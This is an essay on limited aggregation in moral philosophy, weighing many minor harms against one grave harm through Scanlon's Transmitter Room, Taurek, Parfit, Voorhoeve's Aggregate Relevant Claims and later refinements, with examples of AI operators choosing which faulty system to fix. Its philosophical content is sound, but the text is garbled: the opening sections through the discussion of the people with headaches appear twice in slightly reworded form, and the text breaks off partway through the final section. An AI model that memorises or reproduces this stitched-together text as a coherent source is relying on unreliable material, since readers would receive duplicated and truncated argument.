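# Limited Aggregation and AI Harms: Many Minor Harms against a Few Grave Ones

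## When many small harms compete with one grave harm

Limited aggregation is the view in moral philosophy that smaller harms to many people can together outweigh a greater harm to one person, but only if each smaller harm is serious enough to count against the greater one. Companies that run AI systems can face an extreme form of the choice between many minor harms and a few grave ones, because a single system may affect millions of people, most of them only slightly. Suppose the operator of a popular AI assistant discovers two faults. A display error will give several million users a mild headache. A separate fault in the assistant's medication advice will kill one user, whom nobody can reach in time to warn. Each harm is certain unless its fault is corrected (a merely possible death raises separate problems), and the engineers have time to correct only one.

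Most people would correct the deadly fault without asking how many millions of people the display error affects. Explaining why the number should not matter is harder, because in other choices it clearly does. If the display error were going to paralyse a million people, few would be as sure about correcting the deadly fault instead.

*On Limited Aggregation* (Tomlin 2017) sets out two simpler cases that philosophers use to study the problem. In the first, you can save either one person from death or a larger number of people from paralysis. In the second, the choice is the same except that the larger group faces mild headaches instead of paralysis. The question in both cases is whether the larger group could ever be big enough that you should help them instead of the one person.

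On full aggregation, the answer is yes both times, because we can always sum harms to different people. The only open question is how many minor harms are as bad as one grave harm. If one death is as bad as D mild headaches, then preventing any number of headaches above D takes priority over preventing the death. If D were 50 million, for example, an operator should let one user die to prevent headaches for 50,000,001 others. A higher D only raises the number of headaches needed. Utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, accept this result. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, points out that giving extra weight to the badly off also raises the number needed, but that some number still suffices.

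On the no-aggregation view, a person facing death takes priority over a million people facing paralysis or a million facing headaches, because she has more to lose than any one of them. On the limited aggregation view, enough paralyses can outweigh a death, but no number of mild headaches can.

Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people on both questions, with paraplegia as the middling harm. The last column gives the share whose answers matched each view.

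| View | Can enough paralyses outweigh one death? | Can enough mild headaches? | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation | Yes | Yes | 4.1% |
| No aggregation | No | No | 31.2% |
| Limited aggregation | Yes | No | 63.9% |

The remaining 0.8 per cent oddly answered no to paraplegia and yes to headaches. Most respondents were philosophy students at the London School of Economics or subscribers to a philosophers' mailing list, and Voorhoeve concedes that people already interested in the topic were probably more likely to respond. The survey is decent evidence that the split verdict appeals to more people than the few who defend it in print, but weak evidence about people outside these groups.

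A full aggregationist who wants to avoid the verdict that enough headaches outweigh a death could adjust the values of the harms and keep summing them. Steuwer, in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*, considers two ways to do this. The first treats a death as infinitely bad. Headaches then can't outweigh a death, but neither can any number of slightly lesser harms, and two deaths are no worse than one. The second caps the total badness of any one kind of harm, so that the total for headaches approaches a limit below the badness of a death. The cap has to apply to serious harms too, and near it one more victim adds almost nothing to the total. For some large number n, we should then save n people from a severe disability and one person from a headache rather than save n + 1 people from the disability. Neither repair is attractive, which is part of the case for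 changing the rule about which harms to sum.

### Claims, strength and competition

The literature states the problem in terms of claims, which are people's moral demands to be helped or spared. A person has a claim if and only if her well-being depends on the choice. Voorhoeve holds that a claim is stronger the more the person stands to lose and the worse off she would otherwise be. If the same software error costs two customers the same sum, the poorer one has the stronger claim. The person who would end up worst off does not always have the strongest claim, because someone fairly comfortable who faces a large loss can have a stronger claim than someone in misery who faces a small one.

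Claims compete when no choice satisfies all of them. If the engineers had had time to fix both faults, the claims to be spared the headaches and the death would not have competed, and the operator would have owed everyone a correction. A claim is relevant when it is strong enough, relative to the strongest competing claim, to be worth counting. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, builds this idea into an explicit rule, Aggregate Relevant Claims. Liao and Lim (2024), in *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots*, define limited aggregation more loosely, as the view that we should sometimes satisfy the largest aggregate of competing claims, depending on their strength.

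### The Transmitter Room

The best-known example of many trivial claims competing with a serious one comes from T. M. Scanlon's book *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Equipment has crushed his hand, and he is receiving extremely painful shocks. The station can free him now only by going off the air for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that a great many people are watching. If it waits until the match ends in an hour, his injury will not get worse, but the shocks will continue.

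Scanlon expected readers to say that the station should free Jones at once, however many people were watching. Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, a blog post written during that year's tournament, allowed that some Harvard philosophers might act immediately but thought the example failed as an appeal to what most people believe. Bertram's joking objection has a point, because nobody dies in this case and the viewers lose something many of them care about. A reader can doubt that the station should free Jones at once and still refuse to sacrifice a life to prevent headaches.

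Scanlon later changed his mind about the explanation. His theory, contractualism, makes an act wrong if any principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. In 1998 he compared a person's objection to a principle with only the strongest individual objection on the other side. That test clearly favors rescuing Jones, since no single viewer's disappointment comes near his pain. But it gives no straightforward reason to rescue five strangers from a rising tide rather than one, because each of the five has exactly as much to lose as the one. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025), Scanlon calls the ban on summing a mistake. He now thinks that a principle that lets the rescuer save the smaller group fails to take account of some people's reasons. He allows reasons to be added together if they are relevant to the decision, and the viewers' enjoyment is not relevant to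 whether Jones should go on suffering. He admits that he has no general account of when a reason is relevant.

### Taurek's challenge to counting

In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), John Taurek used the choice between rescuing five strangers and rescuing one to argue against counting lives at all. In his example, six people will die without a drug. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, and each of the other five needs only a fifth of it. Most people would give it to the five. Taurek would flip a coin, so that all six have an even chance of living, and he would do the same with fifty people in place of the five.

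Taurek first supposes that the drug belongs to David. David would then do no wrong by keeping it, and the five may not take it from him. Taurek argues that what David may do for himself, someone else may do on his behalf. So a third party who owns the drug has no duty to save the five, unless she has made them a promise or owes them something special. If someone objects that five deaths are worse than one, David can answer, "Worse for whom?" The five deaths are worse for the five, and David's death is worse for David. Taurek denies that there is any further sense of "worse" that should move David to prefer his own death. In a burning house, Taurek would save five valuable objects before one because together they are worth five times as much to him. But he cares about a person's loss because of what it means to that person, and it means no more to her if four others die too.

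The argument's weak step is the one from David to the third party. Parfit (1978) replies in *Innumerate Ethics* that a permission to favour oneself does not extend to third parties. Perhaps I may save my own arm rather than a stranger's life, but it does not follow that a bystander may save my arm and let the stranger die when she could make either rescue without any sacrifice. Taurek accepts that the bystander may do this, but few others will.

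His view is also stranger than no aggregation as defined above, which requires saving one person's life before another's arm because the claim to life is stronger. Taurek imposes no such duty. On both views, one person's loss cannot be added to another's. Taurek does soften his verdict for public resources. He suggests that the captain of a Coast Guard ship may well have a duty to steer towards the larger group of stranded islanders, because those with an equal claim on the ship could have agreed beforehand to a policy that gives each of them the best chance of rescue. A company with millions of subscribers seems more like that captain than like the private owner of a drug, so it is not obvious that the company should flip Taurek's coin.

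### Two reasons against summing trivial harms

Taurek supports his refusal by remarking that many people's minor headaches do not add up to anyone's migraine. The idea behind this remark, which philosophers call the separateness of persons, is that harms to different people do not combine into a harm that anyone suffers. In the operator's case, the worst off of the five million people with headaches has a mild headache, while the person on the other side loses her life. Steuwer traces the complaint that summing ignores this difference through John Rawls, Robert Nozick and Thomas Nagel, who all resisted treating a population as one large person.

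Parfit thinks the pain argument confuses a factual claim with a moral one. Nobody feels the sum of many people's pain. But we readily say that a person who has fifty headaches suffers more than if she had one, even though she never feels all fifty at once. In the same sense, fifty people with one headache each suffer about as much in total. Whether suffering spread over many people should *matter* more is a moral question, and the fact that no one person feels all of it does not settle that question.

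The argument from the separateness of persons also rules out more than a defender of limited aggregation wants. Nobody suffers the sum of a thousand paralyses, just as nobody suffers the sum of many minor harms. If that were enough to forbid adding up the minor harms, it would also forbid adding up the paralyses, and no aggregation would be allowed.

Limited aggregation needs a reason against adding up headaches that doesn't also rule out adding up paralyses. Its defenders find one in respect for the person with most at stake. Steuwer describes the motive as making a decision that respects everyone with a claim, including those we fail to save. Suppose the engineers had to explain their choice to the user who is about to die. If they are preventing a thousand paralyses, they can point to people who each face the ruin of the life they had planned. If they are preventing headaches, nobody's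 loss is remotely like hers, and they can only cite the number of people affected. On this view, letting that number decide treats her life as something that enough trivial harms could outweigh. Unlike the separateness of persons, this reason depends on the gap between the two harms, but it leaves open how wide the gap must be.

### The people with the headaches

The full aggregationist first replies that we owe respect to the people with headaches too, and that a rule giving their headaches no weight gives them no say in the decision. *Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) presses a similar question against Taurek. If five people would each suffer the same loss as one other person, why should the losses of the additional people count for nothing? Parfit answered Taurek that we save the larger number precisely because we give everyone equal weight. "Each counts for one," he wrote, and "That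 is why more count for more." Applied to unequal harms, this reasoning implies that a headache should get a small weight, in proportion to its size, rather than none.

Defenders of limited aggregation can answer that claims which are irrelevant beside a grave one still matter in other choices. In Scanlon's example, the television company should schedule routine maintenance for an hour when few people are watching, because interrupting viewers matters, and interrupting more of them matters more. Those interruptions stop counting only when Jones needs rescue. Likewise, the operator's display error would deserve urgent work on any other morning, and engineers choosing between two display errors should correct the one that affects more users.

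That answers the charge of contempt, I think fairly well for ordinary numbers, but the full aggregationist can keep raising them.

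## When many small harms compete with one grave harm

Limited aggregation is the view in moral philosophy that smaller harms to many people can together outweigh a greater harm to one person, but only if each smaller harm is serious enough to count against the greater one. Companies that run AI systems can face an extreme form of the choice between many small harms and a few grave ones, because a single system may affect millions of people, most of them slightly. Suppose the operator of a popular AI assistant discovers two faults. A display error will give several million users a mild headache, and an error in the assistant's medication advice will kill one user, whom nobody can warn in time. Both harms are certain (a merely possible death raises separate problems), and the engineers have time to correct only one fault.

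Most people would correct the deadly fault without asking how many millions the display error affects. Explaining why the number should not matter is harder, since it does matter in other choices. If the display error were going to paralyse a million people, few would be so sure that the deadly fault was the one to correct.

Philosophers study the problem through two simpler cases, which Tomlin (2017) sets out in *On Limited Aggregation*. In the first, you can save either one person from death or a larger number of people from paralysis. In the second, the larger group faces a mild headache instead. In both cases, the question is whether the larger group could ever be big enough that you should help them.

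Under full aggregation, the answer to both questions is yes, because we can always sum harms to different people. The only open question is how many minor harms are as bad as one grave harm. If one death is as bad as D mild headaches, then preventing more than D headaches takes priority over preventing the death. If D were 50 million, to pick a figure purely for illustration, an operator should let one user die to spare 50,000,001 others a mild headache. If D were higher, it would take more headaches to outweigh the death, but some number would still be enough. Utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, accept this result. *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (Voorhoeve, 2015) points out that giving extra weight to the badly off also raises the number of headaches required but does not avoid the result.

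On the no-aggregation view, neither a million paralyses nor a million headaches can outweigh one death, because the person facing death has the most to lose. On limited aggregation, enough paralyses can outweigh a death, but no number of mild headaches can.

Voorhoeve reports an online survey in which 532 people were asked both questions, with paraplegia as the middling harm. The last column shows the share whose answers matched each view.

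| View | Can enough paralyses outweigh one death? | Can enough mild headaches? | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation | Yes | Yes | 4.1% |
| No aggregation | No | No | 31.2% |
| Limited aggregation | Yes | No | 63.9% |

The remaining 0.8 per cent oddly answered no to paraplegia and yes to headaches. Most respondents were philosophy students at the London School of Economics or subscribers to a philosophers' mailing list, and Voorhoeve concedes that people already interested in the topic were probably more likely to respond. The survey is decent evidence that the split verdict appeals to more people than the few authors who defend it in print, but weak evidence of how people outside philosophy would answer.

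A full aggregationist who dislikes the headache verdict could keep summing harms but adjust their values. Steuwer considers two such repairs in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*. The first treats a death as infinitely bad. No number of headaches could then outweigh a death, but neither could any number of slightly lesser harms, and two deaths would be no worse than one. The second caps the total badness of any one kind of harm, so that headaches approach a limit below the badness of a death. The cap has to apply to serious harms too, and near it one more victim makes almost no difference to the total. For some large number n, we should then save n people from a severe disability and one person from a headache rather than save n + 1 people from the disability. The problems with both repairs are part of the case for changing the rule about which harms to sum.

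### Claims, strength and competition

The literature states the problem in terms of claims. A claim is a person's moral demand for help or protection, and she has one if and only if her well-being depends on the choice. For Voorhoeve, a claim is stronger the more the person stands to lose and the worse off she would otherwise be. If the same software error costs two customers the same sum, the poorer one has the stronger claim. Because both factors matter, someone fairly comfortable who faces a large loss can have a stronger claim than someone in misery who faces a small one.

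Claims compete when no available choice satisfies all of them. If the engineers had had time to fix both faults, preventing the headaches would not have competed with preventing the death, and the operator would have owed everyone a correction. A claim is relevant when it is strong enough, relative to the strongest competing claim, to be worth counting. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, turns this idea into an explicit rule, Aggregate Relevant Claims. Liao and Lim (2024), in *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots*, define limited aggregation more loosely, as the view that we should sometimes satisfy the largest aggregate of competing claims, depending on how strong the claims are.

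### The Transmitter Room

The best-known example of many trivial claims competing with a serious one comes from T. M. Scanlon's book *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Equipment has crushed his hand, and he is receiving extremely painful shocks. Freeing him would take the station off the air for fifteen minutes of a World Cup match that a great many people are watching. If the station waits until the match ends, his injury will not get worse, but the shocks will continue for up to an hour.

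Scanlon expected readers to say that the station should free Jones at once, however large the audience. In the blog post *Philosophers and the World Cup*, Bertram (2006) allowed that some Harvard philosophers might do so, but thought the example failed as an appeal to a conviction most people share. His joking objection has some force because nobody dies in this case and many viewers care a good deal about what they would lose. A reader can doubt that the station should free Jones at once and still refuse to let one person die to prevent many headaches.

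Scanlon later changed his mind about the explanation. His theory, contractualism, makes an act wrong if any principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. In 1998 he compared a person's objection to a principle with only the strongest single objection on the other side. This test favors Jones, because his pain is far worse than any one viewer's disappointment. But it gives no straightforward reason to rescue five strangers from a rising tide rather than one, because all six have the same amount to lose. Scanlon added a tie-breaking argument to deal with this, but he no longer thinks it works as he put it. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) calls the ban on summing a mistake, because a principle that lets the rescuer save the smaller group ignores some people's reasons. He now allows reasons to add up if they are relevant to the decision, and he does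 not think the viewers' enjoyment is relevant to whether Jones should go on suffering. He admits that he has no general account of when a reason is relevant.

### Taurek's challenge to counting

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, had already argued more radically against counting. He imagines six strangers who will die without a drug. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, and each of the other five needs only a fifth of it. Most people would give it to the five, but Taurek would flip a coin to give all six an even chance of living. He would do the same if the choice were between David and fifty people.

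Taurek first supposes that the drug belongs to David. David would then do no wrong by keeping it, and the five may not take it from him. Taurek then holds that someone else may do for David what David may do for himself. So a third party with a drug of her own has no duty to save the five, unless she has made them a promise or has some other special obligation to them. If someone objects that five deaths are worse than one, David can ask, "Worse for whom?" The five deaths are worse for the five, and his own death is worse for him. Taurek denies that there is any further sense of "worse" that should move David to prefer his own death. Taurek would save five equally valuable objects from a burning house before one, because together they are worth five times as much to him. But he cares about a person's loss because of what it means to that person, and it means no more to her if four others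 die too.

The step from David to the third party is the weak one. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replies that a permission to favour oneself does not extend to third parties. Perhaps I may save my own arm rather than a stranger's life, but it does not follow that a bystander may save my arm and let the stranger die when she could make either rescue without any sacrifice. Taurek accepts that the bystander may do this, but few others will.

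Taurek's view is also stranger than no aggregation. A believer in no aggregation must save one person's life rather than another's arm, because the claim to life is stronger, but Taurek imposes no such duty. On both views, one person's loss cannot be added to another's. Taurek softens his verdict for public resources. He suggests that the captain of a Coast Guard ship may well have a duty to steer towards the larger group of stranded islanders, because those with an equal claim on the ship could have agreed beforehand to a policy that gives each of them the best chance. A company with millions of subscribers looks more like that captain than like the private owner of a drug, so Taurek's coin flip would not obviously be the right way for it to choose.

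### Two reasons against summing trivial harms

Taurek supports his refusal by remarking that many people's minor headaches do not add up to anyone's migraine. The remark reflects what philosophers call the separateness of persons, the idea that harms to different people do not combine into a harm that anyone suffers. Among millions of users with headaches, even the one who has it worst has only a mild headache, while the person on the other side loses her life. Steuwer counts John Rawls, Robert Nozick and Thomas Nagel among the many philosophers who have shared this suspicion of adding up harms.

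Parfit thinks the pain argument confuses a factual claim with a moral one. Nobody feels the sum, but we readily say that a person who has fifty headaches suffers more than if she had one, even though she never feels all fifty at once. Fifty headaches spread across fifty people involve about as much suffering, in the same sense. Whether suffering spread over many people should *matter* more is a moral question, and the fact that no single mind contains all of that suffering does not answer it.

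Appealing to the separateness of persons also rules out more than a defender of limited aggregation wants. No one suffers the sum of a thousand paralyses, just as no one suffers the sum of many minor harms. If that were enough to forbid adding harms up, it would forbid all aggregation.

Defenders of limited aggregation need a reason not to add up headaches that still allows adding up paralyses, and they find one in respect for the person with the most at stake. Steuwer wants a decision that respects everyone with a claim, including those we fail to save. If the engineers let the user die to prevent a thousand paralyses, they can explain to her that each of those people faces a drastic and permanent loss. If they do it to prevent headaches, nobody they help faces a loss remotely like hers, and they can justify the choice only by the number of people. On this view, letting that number decide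 treats her life as something that enough trivial harms could outweigh. Unlike the separateness of persons, this reason depends on the gap between the harms, though it leaves open how wide the gap must be.

### The people with the headaches

Full aggregationists first reply that we owe respect to the people with headaches too, because ignoring a headache means ignoring the person who has it. *Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) raises a similar objection to Taurek. If five people would each suffer the same loss as one other person, why should the losses of the additional people count for nothing? Parfit held that we save the larger number because we give everyone equal weight. "Each counts for one," he wrote. "That is why more count for more." Applied to unequal harms, the idea is that a headache should get a small weight, in proportion to its size, rather than none.

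Defenders of limited aggregation can answer that a claim that is irrelevant in one choice still matters in others. In Scanlon's example, a television company planning routine maintenance should pick an hour when few people are watching, because interruptions matter to viewers and interrupting more viewers is worse. The same interruptions stop counting only when they are weighed against helping Jones. Likewise, the display error would deserve urgent work on any other morning, and if the engineers had to choose between two display errors, they should correct the one that affects more users.

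That answers much of the charge of disregard. But it is still odd that, once a life is at stake, the operator should act the same way whether the display error affects one user or every user on Earth.

### Worse outcomes and whom to help

Parfit makes the problem harder by comparing the pains within one life. Suppose Z faces a day of agony, about fifty times as intense as a day of minor pain. A thousand days of the minor pain would be worse for him, and he would choose the agony. If the thousand pains are worse in one life, it is hard to see why they would not also be worse when spread across a thousand people. Someone who still wants to help Z can agree with Taurek that pains in different lives do not sum at all. Or she can accept that the thousand pains are the worse outcome and hold that we ought to help Z anyway, because how urgent a moral claim is need not match how bad an outcome is.

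The second option separates the question of which outcome is worse from the question of whom we ought to help. As Tomlin explains, Larry Temkin applies limited aggregation to outcomes, holding that fifty cases of quadriplegia are worse than virtually any number of minor nosebleeds, while Scanlon, Voorhoeve and Frances Kamm are concerned with whom to save. Critics accuse both forms of inconsistency, but Tomlin finds the charge more serious for claims about which outcome is better. In practice, the two questions can also have different answers. An operator may believe that fifty million headaches are a worse outcome than one death and still think she ought to correct the deadly fault. And someone who would let enough headaches outweigh a death need not think that she may kill a person to prevent them.

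Rescue cases leave aside who caused the danger. Steuwer confines his defence of limited aggregation to saving people, but an operator whose product gives the fatal advice may owe its victim more than a passing rescuer would. Below, "limited aggregation" means a view about whom we ought to help or spare, except where the badness of outcomes is explicitly mentioned.

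## How a relevant-claims rule decides

Voorhoeve's Aggregate Relevant Claims (ARC) is the best-known attempt to turn limited aggregation into a rule. It has five clauses, which Tomlin quotes. The first three define who has a claim, when claims compete and what makes a claim stronger, as set out above. Under the fourth, a claim is relevant if and only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest claim it competes with. The fifth requires choosing an option that satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

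A full aggregationist could accept the first three clauses and, without the word "relevant", the fifth. The fourth clause distinguishes ARC from full aggregation, but it does not specify how strong a claim must be to count as relevant. Adding a numerical threshold turns ARC into a procedure. Let k be the relevance threshold, a fraction between 0 and 1. If you can help only one of two groups, you first find the strongest claim in each. From each group you then discard every claim weaker than k times the strongest claim in the other group. If the strongest claim in group B has strength S, a claim of strength s in group A counts only if s ≥ kS. Finally, you add up the strengths of the remaining claims in each group and help the group with the larger sum.

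When k is 0, every claim counts and the rule becomes full aggregation. When k is 1, a weaker claim never counts against a stronger one. Equal claims still add up, so you would save five lives rather than one.

### A worked example

The scale below is an invention for illustration. Nobody has measured these harms, and the choice of k = 0.05 is just as arbitrary. (Whether anyone can justify a particular k is a separate question.)

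| Harm to one person | Strength of claim | Weakest claim that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1,000 | 50 |
| Weeks of wrongful detention | 100 | 5 |
| Months of wrongly stopped benefits | 20 | 1 |
| A false content label | 0.1 | 0.005 |

Suppose a government department finds two faults in its AI systems and has time to correct only one. A fault in the ambulance dispatch system will cause one death. A fault in the face recognition system will lead police to detain eleven innocent people for weeks. Each detention has a strength of 100, which is enough to count against a death. Together the detentions come to 1,100, which is more than the death's 1,000, so the department should correct the face recognition system even though one person will die. Ten detentions would equal the death, and with only nine the department should prevent the death.

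Suppose the second fault instead puts a false "misleading" label on a post by each of a hundred million people. Each label has a strength of 0.1, so together they add up to 10 million, as much as 10,000 deaths. A full aggregationist using this scale would correct the labels even if that meant letting 9,999 people die. Under ARC, the department discards the labels before adding anything up, because each falls below the threshold of 50. Only the death, with a strength of 1,000, still counts, so the department prevents it. Another billion labels would make no difference, because whether a claim counts depends on its own strength and not on how many others are like it.

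Whether stopped benefits count depends on the competing harm. They count against a detention, where the threshold is 5, and six people's stopped benefits (120) outweigh one person's detention (100). They do not count against a death, so no number of them can outweigh one, even though stopped benefits can outweigh detentions and detentions can outweigh a death. The charge that limited aggregation leads to cycles comes from this pattern.

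When the relevance threshold is a fixed fraction and relevant claims are simply added, 21 claims that only just count against a death always outweigh it, because each has a twentieth of its strength. So 21 people with claims of strength 50 outweigh the death, but no number of people with claims of strength 49 can. Someone who thinks that barely relevant claims should need far greater numbers must either lower k or give weaker claims less than proportionate weight in the sum. Philosophers' own stipulations follow the same pattern. In an example from *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, four lost limbs match a death and five outweigh it, but no number of lost fingers can.

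### Budgets

ARC applies to claims that compete, but in many real decisions the claims do not quite compete. Tomlin imagines a hospital trust with $1 million. Two patients need life-saving operations that cost $500,000 each, and a billion people need headache pills that cost a tenth of a cent each. The trust cannot help everyone, but it could help any two of these people, so no two claims compete in ARC's sense. A safety team dividing a year of engineering time among several hundred known faults is in much the same position.

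The obvious repair is to compare every claim with the strongest one on the list, but this can exclude weaker claims even when the strongest will be met anyway. Suppose the team can correct a deadly fault in an afternoon and spend the rest of the year either preventing a few detentions, which are slow to fix, or restoring many people's benefits, which is quick. Under the repaired rule, the team must ignore the stopped benefits because they are irrelevant when compared with the death, although it will prevent the death whichever it chooses. Tomlin points out, about a parallel medical case, that respect for the dying person gives no reason to ignore the smaller claims.

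Taking the claims in order works better. The team first asks whether the time needed to prevent the death would do more good if spent on weaker claims that are relevant to the death. It then compares the remaining claims with the strongest one left. Once the team has corrected the deadly fault, the stopped benefits count again.

The method is less clear when the dying person's claim is outweighed, which takes eleven detentions on the invented scale. Suppose the team could prevent twenty detentions in the time it would take to save her. Tomlin leaves open whether the team must prevent all twenty, or may stop once it has prevented enough to justify not saving her and spend the remaining time on stopped benefits. The second plan may help more people, but it uses time that could have saved her life on claims that are irrelevant to hers.

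### Updates that prevent several kinds of harm

So far, each option has prevented only one kind of harm. Voorhoeve's 2014 discussion covers only choices in which the claims on each side are all relevant or all irrelevant. The philosopher Frances Kamm had already applied her Principle of Irrelevant Utilities to mixed groups. Under this principle, some gains and losses are too small to count in a decision when others have much more at stake. In her best-known case, a drug can save A's life, or it can save B's life and also cure C's sore throat. Kamm denies that the sore throat should decide who lives.

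Mixed groups raise the question of whether a claim too weak to count against the strongest claim should be disregarded entirely. Hart (2022), in *Tie-breaks and Two Types of Relevance*, explains the two main answers, using a distinction from Victor Tadros. On global relevance, we compare each claim with the strongest claim it competes with, and disregard those that are too weak by comparison. On local relevance, which Tadros develops, a claim too weak to count against the strongest claim may still count against weaker ones.

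Suppose the department can release only one of two software updates. The first would prevent one death and restore benefits to six people. The second would prevent a different person's death and one detention. Under global relevance, the stopped benefits don't count because a death is among the claims on the other side. The detention still counts, so the second update has the higher total, 1,100 to 1,000. Under local relevance, the two deaths offset each other. That leaves six stopped benefits (120) against one detention (100), so the first update has the higher total.

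Steuwer combines the two ideas in a theory he calls Hybrid Balance Relevant Claims. He balances claims against one another instead of comparing totals. He starts with the strongest claim, because the person who holds it has most reason to complain if we fail her. Several weaker claims can balance a stronger one, but only if they are relevant to it. A balanced claim can no longer settle the decision alone, but it keeps some force. Otherwise the claims of two people in equal danger would cancel each other out, and we would have no duty to save either person.

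Steuwer then adds a veto. A person with a strong claim can exclude any type of claim that is irrelevant to hers if counting it would mean that we fail to save her. In the choice between the updates, counting the stopped benefits would mean that the person whom only the second update can save dies. She can therefore veto them, so the rule favors the second update.

The table compares the three approaches on that choice and two others. For local relevance, it assumes that balancing starts with the strongest claim.

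| First update prevents | Second update prevents | Global relevance | Local relevance | Steuwer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 death, 6 stopped benefits | 1 death, 1 detention | Second | First | Second |
| 1 death, 1 detention | 10 detentions, 6 stopped benefits | First | Second | First |
| 1 death, 6 stopped benefits | 11 detentions | First | First | First |

In the middle row, ten detentions balance the death, which leaves one detention against six stopped benefits. The stopped benefits would then decide the case and the person facing death would die, but Steuwer's rule lets her veto them, which saves her. In the bottom row, the stopped benefits are on her side, so she has no reason to veto them, and they decide the case in her favour. Global relevance gives the same answer there only if we compare the stopped benefits with the detentions on the other side. If we compared them with the death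 on their own side, they would not count, and the second update would win by 1,100 to 1,000. ARC's fourth clause allows both readings, and some of the most serious objections to the rule start from that ambiguity.

Steuwer has a good reason for the veto. Without it, severe impairments might balance a death with one left over, moderate impairments might balance that one with one left over, and so on, until a single sore throat decided who lived. But under the veto, whether a weak claim counts also depends on whom it helps. Hart objects with a case, translated here into the invented scale. One update prevents a death and 20 stopped benefits, and the other prevents ten detentions and 19 stopped benefits. On Steuwer's view, the extra stopped benefit decides in favour of the dying person. If the other update prevented 21 stopped benefits, the dying person would veto them all and the result would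 be a tie. Hart thinks the people with stopped benefits could fairly complain that their claims mattered only when useful to her. Steuwer's defence is that we owe the dying person a justification she can respect, and that counting claims in her favour does not deprive anyone else of one.

Hart's own method balances identical claims first. In the middle row of the table, this sets one detention against another, which leaves one death to be weighed against only nine detentions. The dying person's claim then wins without needing a veto.

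All these views give the same answer to a choice between one deadly fault and any number of false labels. They differ on model updates, moderation policies and changes to a decision threshold that alter several kinds of error at once, especially when people with moderate claims are on one side or both. Since few updates change only one thing, a company that adopted "limited aggregation" as its policy would still have to specify which version it meant.

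Liao and Lim use a fixed line instead of comparing claims with one another. Claims above the line all count against one another, and claims below it never count against those above. If stopped benefits were above the line, 51 of them would outweigh a death (1,020 to 1,000), although under ARC with k = 0.05 no number could. When all the claims on both sides are below the line, Liao and Lim prefer to say that we may satisfy either set. If false labels were below it, a platform may correct one user's label rather than a hundred million other users' labels, which is hard to accept.

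### Ties between grave harms

Two AI policies may lead to the same number of deaths but different numbers of minor harms. If the same people will die under either policy, the choice makes no difference to them, so they have no claims under ARC's first clause. The department should then compare only the minor harms and choose the policy that prevents the greater total of relevant ones.

The case is harder when different people die under each policy, as in Kamm's example of the sore throat. Bourguignon and Mossé's *How to Count Sore Throats* distinguishes three positions. The simplest form of local relevance lets any claim break a tie, because the two deaths offset each other and only the sore throat is left. Tadros himself says this seems wrong. Global relevance lets a claim break a tie between deaths only if it could also count against a death. The third position, which Kamm and Hart hold,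 is that some claims are too weak ever to outweigh a death but strong enough to decide between two deaths.

Hart supports this with the case of a doctor who can send her resources to only one of two wards. Ward A has a dying man, and Ward B has a hundred people who will each lose a hand. If no number of lost hands can outweigh a life, she should choose Ward A. Then a second dying patient arrives in Ward B. Hart thinks she should now choose Ward B rather than toss a coin, though he would not let a speck of dust in someone's eye decide between two lives. He therefore uses two thresholds. A claim must meet the higher one to count against a stronger claim, but only the lower one to settle the decision when the stronger claims are balanced.

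The second threshold affects the result in the top row of the table. Suppose a claim needs a hundredth of a death's strength to break a tie, which is 10 on the invented scale. Stopped benefits meet that threshold, so the rule favors the first update. If the threshold were 30 instead, stopped benefits could still balance the detention but could not break the tie, and the department would have to toss a coin.

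Bourguignon and Mossé give a reason for a lower threshold. When two people's claims to life are tied, fairness requires giving each of them an even chance, and letting a third person's claim break the tie takes that chance away from one of them. So a claim can break the tie only if it could count against a 50 per cent chance of survival. If a claim to that chance is half as strong as a claim to life, the threshold on the invented scale falls from 50 to 25. A harm of strength 30 could then break the tie, but stopped benefits, at 20, could not. The halving is only a first guess, because a fair chance may be worth more to someone than its expected benefit. Their explanation also counts against letting a minor claim decide at the end of a longer series of balanced claims, since that takes away the same even chance.

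Each person's fair chance shrinks as the number of options grows. Suppose a department must choose among N policies, each saving a different person. If the claim to a fair chance weakens in proportion, the threshold is 50 divided by N. Stopped benefits could then break a tie among three policies, and a single false label could break a tie among 500. Bourguignon and Mossé also consider the opposite view, that a claim to a fair chance keeps significant weight however small the chance becomes. On that view, letting a trivial harm break the tie is worse when there are more people, because it takes a fair chance away from each of them.

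Suppose, finally, that two policies would each cause one death, but of different people, and that one policy would also spare a hundred million people a false label. Even one label would decide the choice on simple local relevance, whereas all hundred million together would not on ARC or on Hart's view with either threshold above. A coin toss seems defensible if two known patients are waiting for an ambulance. It is much less attractive when a company is choosing a policy in advance and every user runs the same small risk of death either way, because the toss gives nobody a better chance of survival and may leave a hundred million people with a false label.

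## Tests for whether a lesser harm counts against a greater one

The relevance threshold of 0.05 in the worked examples was arbitrary, and a company that wanted to use ARC would need a better reason for the threshold it chose. Voorhoeve looks for one in how far people may put their own interests ahead of a stranger's. Most people accept that you may keep your own leg rather than give it up to save a stranger's life, but not that you may let a stranger die to avoid a migraine. On his view, a lesser harm counts against a greater one if and only if you may spare yourself the lesser harm rather than save a stranger from the greater one.

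### From self-concern to relevance

Voorhoeve sees full aggregation and no aggregation as two ways of showing people equal concern. Under no aggregation, we compare people's claims in pairs, and from an impartial standpoint the stronger claim wins every comparison.

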